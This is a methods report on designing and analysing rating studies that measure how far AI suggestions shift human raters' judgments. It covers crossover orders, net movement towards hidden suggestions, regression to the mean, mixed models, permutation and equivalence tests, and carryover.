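Lane and colleagues' data might already contain a partial answer. They randomized the order of the conditions, so some screeners judged proposals without recommendations after working with GPT-4's, and others did so before seeing any. The main analysis adjusts for order but doesn't compare these two groups. If the screeners who had already seen recommendations were stricter without them than those who hadn't, they had kept applying GPT-4's standard, at least until the end of a session of 60 to 90 minutes.

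## Testing for change beyond the unassisted baseline

To tell whether an AI changed someone's judgment, researchers need to know how much that judgment would have changed without it. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants changed an average of 16.15% of their first labels after seeing an AI's suggestions. Without an unassisted baseline, researchers can't tell how many of these changes the AI caused.

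### What to estimate

For one rater and one output, the quantity of interest is:

judgment shift = expected judgment with the suggestion in view − expected judgment without it

For a yes-or-no label, the expected judgment is the probability of a yes. Researchers then average the shift over raters and outputs, using the same raters and outputs on both sides of the subtraction.

The answer may depend on how long raters have had the AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the effect of seeing advice for the first time from the further effect of getting used to it. If a first suggestion moves raters by 10 points and months of use add another 5, the effect of permanent assistance is 15 points. They also define a "skilling effect", the difference between people who have just lost the AI and people who never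 had it. Their definitions concern the outcomes of decisions, such as patients' health, but work equally well for judgments.

### Four orders of judging

Suppose 20 raters judge the same 120 outputs twice, two weeks apart. For each rater, a computer randomly assigns 30 outputs to each of four orders, which gives 600 repeated judgments per order.

| First judgment | Second judgment | What the order shows |
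|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | Unassisted | How much judgments change without help, through noise, practice or events between the sessions |
| Unassisted | Assisted | How much they change when a suggestion appears |
| Assisted | Unassisted | Whether the change reverses when the suggestion is gone |
| Assisted | Assisted | How steady assisted judgments are, and whether raters respond differently to a suggestion the second time |

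Because both sessions contain assisted and unassisted judgments, anything that affects a whole session affects both conditions. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis with and without an AI, 28 days apart and in random order. The odds of a correct answer were 24% lower in the second session, according to one of the study's two answer keys. If everyone had worked without the AI first, this decline would have hidden part of any benefit from the AI.

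Medical researchers call the four-order arrangement a Balaam design. *Submitted for Your Consideration*, a paper on clinical trials, points out that no patient in a Balaam trial gets both treatments more than once, so the trial can't separate a patient's individual response from other variation. Rating studies mostly avoid this problem because each rater judges many outputs in every order. The design is also "strongly balanced", meaning that each condition comes immediately before every condition, including itself, equally often (*Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*). This helps analysts separate the effect of assistance from the after-effects of an earlier assisted judgment.

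The AI should generate a suggestion for every output before anyone rates it, and the software should record the suggestion but hide it during unassisted judgments. Analysts can then check whether unassisted raters' judgments also move towards suggestions they have never seen.

### Why flip rates can mislead

Comparing flip rates with and without AI help can miss a change in raters' judgments. Suppose raters choose answer A 90% of the time when unassisted and 99% of the time when an AI recommends it. Two unassisted judgments will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.90 × 0.10), while an unassisted and an assisted judgment will differ 10.8% of the time (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99). The flip rate falls even though the recommendation increases how often raters choose A by nine percentage points.

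The flip rate can also rise when raters haven't moved towards the suggestions on average. If an AI makes raters less sure, so that probabilities of 90% fall to 70% and those of 10% rise to 30%, the flip rate rises from 18% to 34%. Movements towards and away from the AI's suggestions cancel out as long as it recommends each answer equally often in both groups.

A better measure uses the direction of the flips:

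net movement = (flips towards the suggestion − flips away from it) / number of repeats

In the first example, 9.9% of judgments flip towards A and 0.9% flip away, so the net movement is nine percentage points, equal to the shift. Between two unassisted judgments, 9% flip each way, so the net movement is zero.

Wang and Baiocchi have similar categories. A "yielding" decision would match the suggestion only if the person saw it, and a "contrarian" one only if the person didn't. One of their formulas assumes that nobody is contrarian. Net movement doesn't need this assumption. Noisy ratings would make the assumption hard to check, because ordinary wavering produces flips in both directions.

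### A worked example

| | Unassisted twice | Unassisted, then assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 600 | 600 |
| Flips towards the suggestion | 36 | 90 |
| Flips away from it | 36 | 30 |
| Flip rate | 12% | 20% |
| Net movement | 0 points | 10 points |

To test the difference of 10 points, an analyst scores each repeat +1 for a flip towards the suggestion, −1 for a flip away and 0 for no flip. The variance of these scores is 0.12 in the first column and 0.20 − 0.10², or 0.19, in the second. The standard error of the difference is √((0.12 + 0.19)/600), or 2.3 points, so *z* (the difference divided by its standard error) is 4.4. If there were no effect, a *z* above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual.

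This calculation treats all 1,200 repeats as independent, but they come from only 20 people. If the effect of assistance varies between raters with a standard deviation of about 18 points, the variance of the result quadruples and *z* falls to 2.2, which is much weaker evidence but still above the usual threshold of 1.96. For the eight-point difference in flip rates, *z* would be 3.8 with independent repeats and 1.9 with the quadrupled variance.

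Net movement towards the AI's suggestion can miss other kinds of change. If the AI recommends yes for half the outputs and no for the other half, and its presence makes raters say yes more often to everything, movement towards the suggestion in the first half cancels movement away from it in the second. Analysts should therefore also calculate net movement towards yes.

Net movement has the advantage of not requiring an answer key. Baltay and colleagues recorded each student's answer just before and just after the AI's answer appeared. By the labels in the public database that supplied the X-rays, 184 changes were from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong. But a panel of radiologists found 23 of the 50 X-rays indeterminate, and these accounted for 116 of the changes to a right answer and 26 of the changes to a wrong one. On the other 27 X-rays, by the panel's labels, 61 changes were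 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. The apparent benefit came largely from X-rays whose correct answer was in doubt, but that doubt doesn't affect whether a student moved towards the AI's answer.

Those immediate revisions also had no control, because the students never reconsidered an X-ray without seeing the AI's answer. Each student did judge every X-ray twice without assistance, 28 days apart. Average accuracy against the database labels was 60.4% both times, but many individual answers could have flipped and cancelled out in the average.

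### Why unassisted raters need hidden suggestions

In the worked example, suppose raters' first judgments disagreed with the AI's suggestion in 240 of the 600 repeats in each column. Among these disagreements, 90 of the 240 assisted judgments (37.5%) switched to match the suggestion. So did 36 of the 240 unassisted judgments (15%), although the raters never saw the suggestion in those repeats. The unassisted switches reflect regression to the mean, which occurs in any analysis that selects outputs by their first ratings. An analyst who attributed the full 37.5% to the AI would therefore overstate its influence.

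Psychologists met this problem in studies of conformity. In the usual experiment, people rated how attractive faces were, saw a "group rating" above or below their own, and rated the faces again half an hour later. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, repeated this experiment with 13 students and 280 faces but never showed the group ratings. The students' second ratings still moved towards the unseen group ratings, and the usual analysis indicated strong conformity. A high first rating leaves more room for a lower group rating than for a higher one, and high ratings tend to fall the second time. Matching faces by first rating removed the effect.

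Some conformity is real. In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) randomly divided 54 women into two groups. One saw the group ratings, while for the other the computer generated the ratings but hid them. Both groups seemed to conform, but those who saw the ratings moved significantly further. The difference between the two groups' shifts is the influence of seeing the ratings, and the same subtraction works for AI suggestions.

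The problem is worst when the suggestion depends on the rater's first answer, for example when a chatbot reads the answer and argues against it. Fixing all the suggestions in advance prevents this for yes-or-no labels, provided the analyst includes every repeat. With longer scales, if the analyst measures movement from the first score towards the suggestion, even unassisted raters will show some movement, which the analyst must subtract.

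### A model for raters and outputs together

A mixed-effects logistic model uses all four orders at once. It is "mixed" because it combines average effects with effects that vary between raters and outputs:

log-odds of matching the suggestion = baseline + assistance + second session + carryover + rater + output + rater's response to assistance + output's response to assistance + rater-output pair

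The assistance term applies when the rater can see the suggestion. The carryover term applies when a rater judges an output again after first judging it with help. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* sets out similar terms for treatment, period and carryover. The rater and output terms allow agreement with the AI to vary across raters and outputs, even without help. The last term is needed because a rater's two judgments of the same output tend to be alike.

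If raters match the suggestions 60% of the time without help and 70% with it, the log-odds rise by 0.44, from 0.41 to 0.85. The model's estimate would be somewhat larger if raters and outputs vary, because it describes the change for a particular rater and output. Researchers should convert the estimate back to percentage points by averaging the predicted probabilities.

The two "response" terms are easy to leave out, but omitting them can produce false positives. In the worked example, an analyst who ignored the variation between raters in their responses would find a significant effect about a third of the time when the true average effect was zero, instead of 5% of the time. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, warn that models without such terms can have "catastrophically high" false positive rates. They recommend including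 every varying effect that the design allows. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, reply that the fullest model can reduce the chance of detecting real effects. The rater's response still seems worth keeping in a study of AI assistance, because raters probably differ in their responses. Beck and colleagues found that people's attitudes to AI were associated with how often they accepted its mistakes.

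The model leaves out any effect of the suggestion that is specific to one rater and one output. Analysts can't distinguish such an effect from random error without repeated observations in each condition, as Barr notes in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (2013).

### A permutation test

A permutation test requires fewer assumptions. If the AI had no effect on anyone, a rater would have given an output the same two judgments whether the computer had assigned it to the unassisted-unassisted order or the unassisted-assisted order. The analyst shuffles the order labels among each rater's 60 outputs in these two orders and recalculates the difference in net movement. After 10,000 shuffles, the *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

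The analyst has to shuffle the labels in the same way the researchers randomized them. Here that means shuffling labels within each rater and keeping the two judgments of each output together. If the researchers had instead paired similar raters and given the AI to one rater in each pair, the analyst would randomly swap the labels within each pair, as *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (2022) describes.

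The conclusions from this test apply only to the raters who took part. To draw conclusions about other raters, an analyst can calculate the effect separately for each rater and randomly reverse the signs of the results. This assumes that if there were no average effect, positive and negative results of the same size would be equally likely. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) includes a test of this type and one for data grouped in two ways, such as by rater and by output. With five raters there are only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is about 0.06, however large the effect. Twenty raters give more than a million combinations.

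### Claiming that nothing changed

A company that wants to show its assistant doesn't influence raters may report no statistically significant difference. A small or noisy study will often produce that result even if the influence is large. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend an equivalence test instead. Researchers first set the limits within which an effect counts as negligible. They can then claim equivalence at the usual 5% level if the effect's 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits.

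Suppose researchers would ignore a net movement of less than three points in either direction. They observe a movement of one point, with a flip rate of 12% and 600 repeats in each column. The standard error is 2 points and the interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3, so the study is inconclusive. With 2,400 repeats in each column, the interval would be −0.6 to 2.6, and they could claim equivalence. If clustering quadrupled the variance, they would need 9,600 repeats in each column for the same precision, from 320 raters instead of 20. Small studies can therefore rarely rule out a weak influence, even though they can detect a strong one.

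Drug regulators have a conventional range for deciding whether two medicines are equivalent, but AI evaluation has no such standard. One reasonable limit is the smallest shift that would change a decision, such as which of two models a company releases. Researchers should choose the limit before they see the data. An average shift within that limit wouldn't rule out strong effects in opposite directions on different raters, which is another reason to estimate how much responses vary between raters.

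### Separating the causes

The tests so far can establish a judgment shift. To find out why it happened, researchers can randomly assign further outputs, or further groups of raters, to other kinds of assistance:

- The rater sees facts relevant to the output, such as quotations from a source, but no verdict.
- The rater sees a verdict that the AI gave to a different output. This works for bare scores and labels, since a written critique would obviously be about something else.
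- The rater sees a deliberately wrong verdict on an output with a known answer.
- The rater works without help in a later session, on both the original outputs and new ones.

The table gives the net movement each explanation predicts, beyond the unassisted baseline. In the facts-only condition, it is movement towards the hidden verdict.

| Explanation | Facts only | Another output's verdict | Wrong verdict | Later, same outputs | Later, new outputs |
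|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater noise | None | None | None | None | None |
| New facts | Yes, if the facts support the verdict | None | Little, if raters can check | Lasts | None, unless the facts also apply |
| Deference | None | Yes | Yes | Mostly fades | None |
| Breaking ties | None | Yes, on close calls | Little, if the answer is clear | Mostly fades | None |
| Moved scale | None | Follows the general level of the verdicts | Same | May last | Similar outputs shift alike |
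| Redefined criterion | Little | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Lasts | Ratings shift, but raters' own choices don't |
| Changed values | Little | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Lasts | Ratings and raters' own choices both shift |

Real raters will often show a mixture. If ordinary suggestions produce a net movement of 10 points and verdicts taken from other outputs produce 6, deference and tie-breaking could account for more than half of the effect. The comparison is rough, because raters may become suspicious of verdicts that don't fit the output and defer less than usual. Anchor outputs, which the AI never comments on, help to show whether a rater's scale has shifted.

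The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart. The best evidence is probably what raters choose for themselves, such as which of two assistants they would rather use. This evidence can still mislead, because a rater may pick a candid assistant after learning from the AI's critiques that confident answers are more often wrong, which is a new fact rather than a new preference. Researchers can reduce this problem by offering choices between answers that everyone knows to be accurate.

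Asking raters whether the AI helped or influenced them is easier but less informative. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, raters who saw suggestions for the New York conversations reported understanding the task better than unassisted raters did, but they failed the comprehension questions about as often.

### Why a lasting shift isn't enough

Suppose raters match the AI's suggestions 70% of the time with help and match the same suggestions 66% of the time without help two weeks later. For outputs they judged without help both times, the match rate is 60%. The initial difference from this baseline was ten points, and six of those points remain after two weeks. Those six points are not necessarily a preference shift.

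But several explanations in the table predict a lasting change, including new facts and a moved scale, and a rater may also remember the earlier score. In *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, six-year-olds who saw other children's ratings of faces still rated the faces closer to those ratings a day later, even with a correction for regression to the mean. The children may have come to find those faces more attractive, or they may have remembered what the group thought. A shift on outputs the AI never discussed is better evidence of changed values, because raters have no AI verdict on those outputs to remember.

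People are more likely to accept a suggestion they already leaned towards, so raters' later ratings would agree more with the AI suggestions they accepted than with those they rejected, even if the AI had no influence. An analyst who compares the two groups of outputs in a later session could mistake this difference for a change in preference caused by the AI.

Researchers made the same mistake for decades when they studied whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, people rated items, chose between two they had rated equally, and then rated everything again. Ratings rose for chosen items and fell for rejected ones. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013), simulated people whose preferences never changed produced the same pattern. Their choices revealed small differences in liking that the first ratings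 had missed, and the second ratings reflected those differences.

The remedy was a control condition in which people rated everything twice before choosing, so that the choice couldn't affect either rating. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the problem, by this or another method, and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier review of standard experiments had put it at 0.61. Choosing does seem to change preferences, but much less than researchers had thought. In a study of AI assistance, analysts can avoid the error by comparing outputs by their randomly assigned order, never by whether the rater accepted the suggestion.

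The control also needs the same gap between judgments. In one study, people made some choices on the first day and rated the items again three years later. For the control condition, they made further choices after that second rating. Izuma and Murayama object that these later choices may have been more or less noisy than the first, which would change the size of the artifact.

### What is established and what is proposed

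Most parts of this test have appeared in published work. The four orders and the terms for session and carryover come from clinical trials, and psychologists have used hidden feedback in studies of conformity. Wang and Baiocchi recommend recording an algorithm's advice even when people can't see it. Mixed models, permutation tests and equivalence tests are standard. Jain and colleagues showed raters evidence without a verdict, and Beck and colleagues showed raters deliberately wrong suggestions.

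This report assembles the combination, which includes net movement towards a hidden suggestion as the main measure for AI-assisted raters, the verdicts borrowed from other outputs, and the table of predictions. The table follows from what each explanation means, but no experiment has tested it as a whole. A pilot study might well show that some rows are harder to tell apart than they look.

### Carryover

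The most serious objection is that raters who first judge an output with AI help may still be influenced by the suggestion when they later judge it without help. The main comparison avoids this by using only the two orders that begin without help. Analysts can also compare the first judgments in all four orders, since at that point no rater has seen an earlier suggestion for the same output.

Suggestions for other outputs are a harder problem, because a rater who sees many of them may learn to judge as the AI does and may carry that habit into unassisted judgments. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 of which examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the algorithm was removed. In one of their models, people follow the AI more as they get used to it. If the AI moves their judgments by 10 points at first and by 20 when they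 have it all the time, a long study that gives it to them for a random half of their judgments will measure an effect of about 15 points.

Carryover can also depend on who sees which cases. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) ran simulations that provided algorithmic advice on the same court cases each time and changed only which judges handled them. The estimated effect of the advice on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for one group of defendants, but hardly at all for another.

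Real trials have found less evidence of carryover, but they may have been unable to detect it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied a judge who saw a risk score for some defendants. Across 1,891 cases, it found no significant evidence that scores shown on one hearing day affected decisions on the next. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), still used only first arrests to make the assumption of no carryover more credible. Baltay and colleagues also found no significant carryover after 28 days among 51 students. As with any claim of no effect, an equivalence test would be more informative.

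A longer gap between sessions lets raters forget particular verdicts, but it won't undo what they have learned or come to value. The better remedy is to add one group of raters who never see the AI and another who always see it. If raters in the four-order design differ from the group that never sees it, even on unassisted judgments, the AI has affected how they work without it. That effect would invalidate the simple comparison, but it is also the kind of lasting influence the later session is meant to detect.

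### Cost

The worked example takes 4,800 judgments. At two minutes each, that is 160 hours of work, or eight hours per rater, not counting the extra conditions needed to tell causes apart. Still, having the same people judge twice is fairly efficient. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* notes that a crossover trial can in theory use half as many participants, or fewer, to match the precision of a trial with separate groups.

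A team with a small budget could run only the two orders that begin without help, which halves the work and keeps the main comparison. It should recruit more raters before adding outputs. If 40 raters each supplied 15 repeats per order, instead of 20 raters each supplying 30, the number of judgments would stay the same, but *z* in the clustered example would rise from 2.2 to 2.8.

Protecting against carryover takes more participants. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the algorithm, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. In their simulations of growing reliance with strong carryover, this design needed at least 175 people to be more accurate overall than randomizing each decision. With weak carryover, it needed about 3,700. The median trial in their review had 89. For most rating studies, a separate group that never sees the AI is probably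 a more realistic safeguard.

Raters may also drop out between sessions. In the X-ray study, 17 of the 68 students missed the second session. If raters who dislike the AI are less likely to come back, those who remain will make the group seem more receptive to it than it originally was. Researchers should therefore report how many raters dropped out after each kind of session.

### Blinding

Raters always know whether they can see a suggestion, whereas patients in a drug trial needn't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Raters may agree with a suggestion because they think the researchers expect them to, or disagree to show their independence. The nearest thing to a placebo is a verdict taken from another output, which looks like a real suggestion but contains no information about the output being rated. If raters follow these verdicts as often as real suggestions, the content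 of the suggestions probably matters little.

Researchers can also make the unassisted condition feel more like the assisted one. Yu and Chen told participants that a group rating was on the screen but they wouldn't be able to see it, and participants later said they had believed this. Researchers could likewise tell raters, truthfully, that the AI has assessed every output and that its assessment is sometimes hidden. This would balance any effect of knowing that an AI has assessed the output, but not the effect of seeing its assessment.

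Raters who notice wrong or borrowed verdicts may stop trusting the AI, which would make its ordinary suggestions look less influential than they are. It is safer to show these verdicts to separate raters, or after the main comparison is complete. Researchers should also tell those raters afterwards which verdicts were false, and keep the affected ratings out of any data used to train or evaluate a model.
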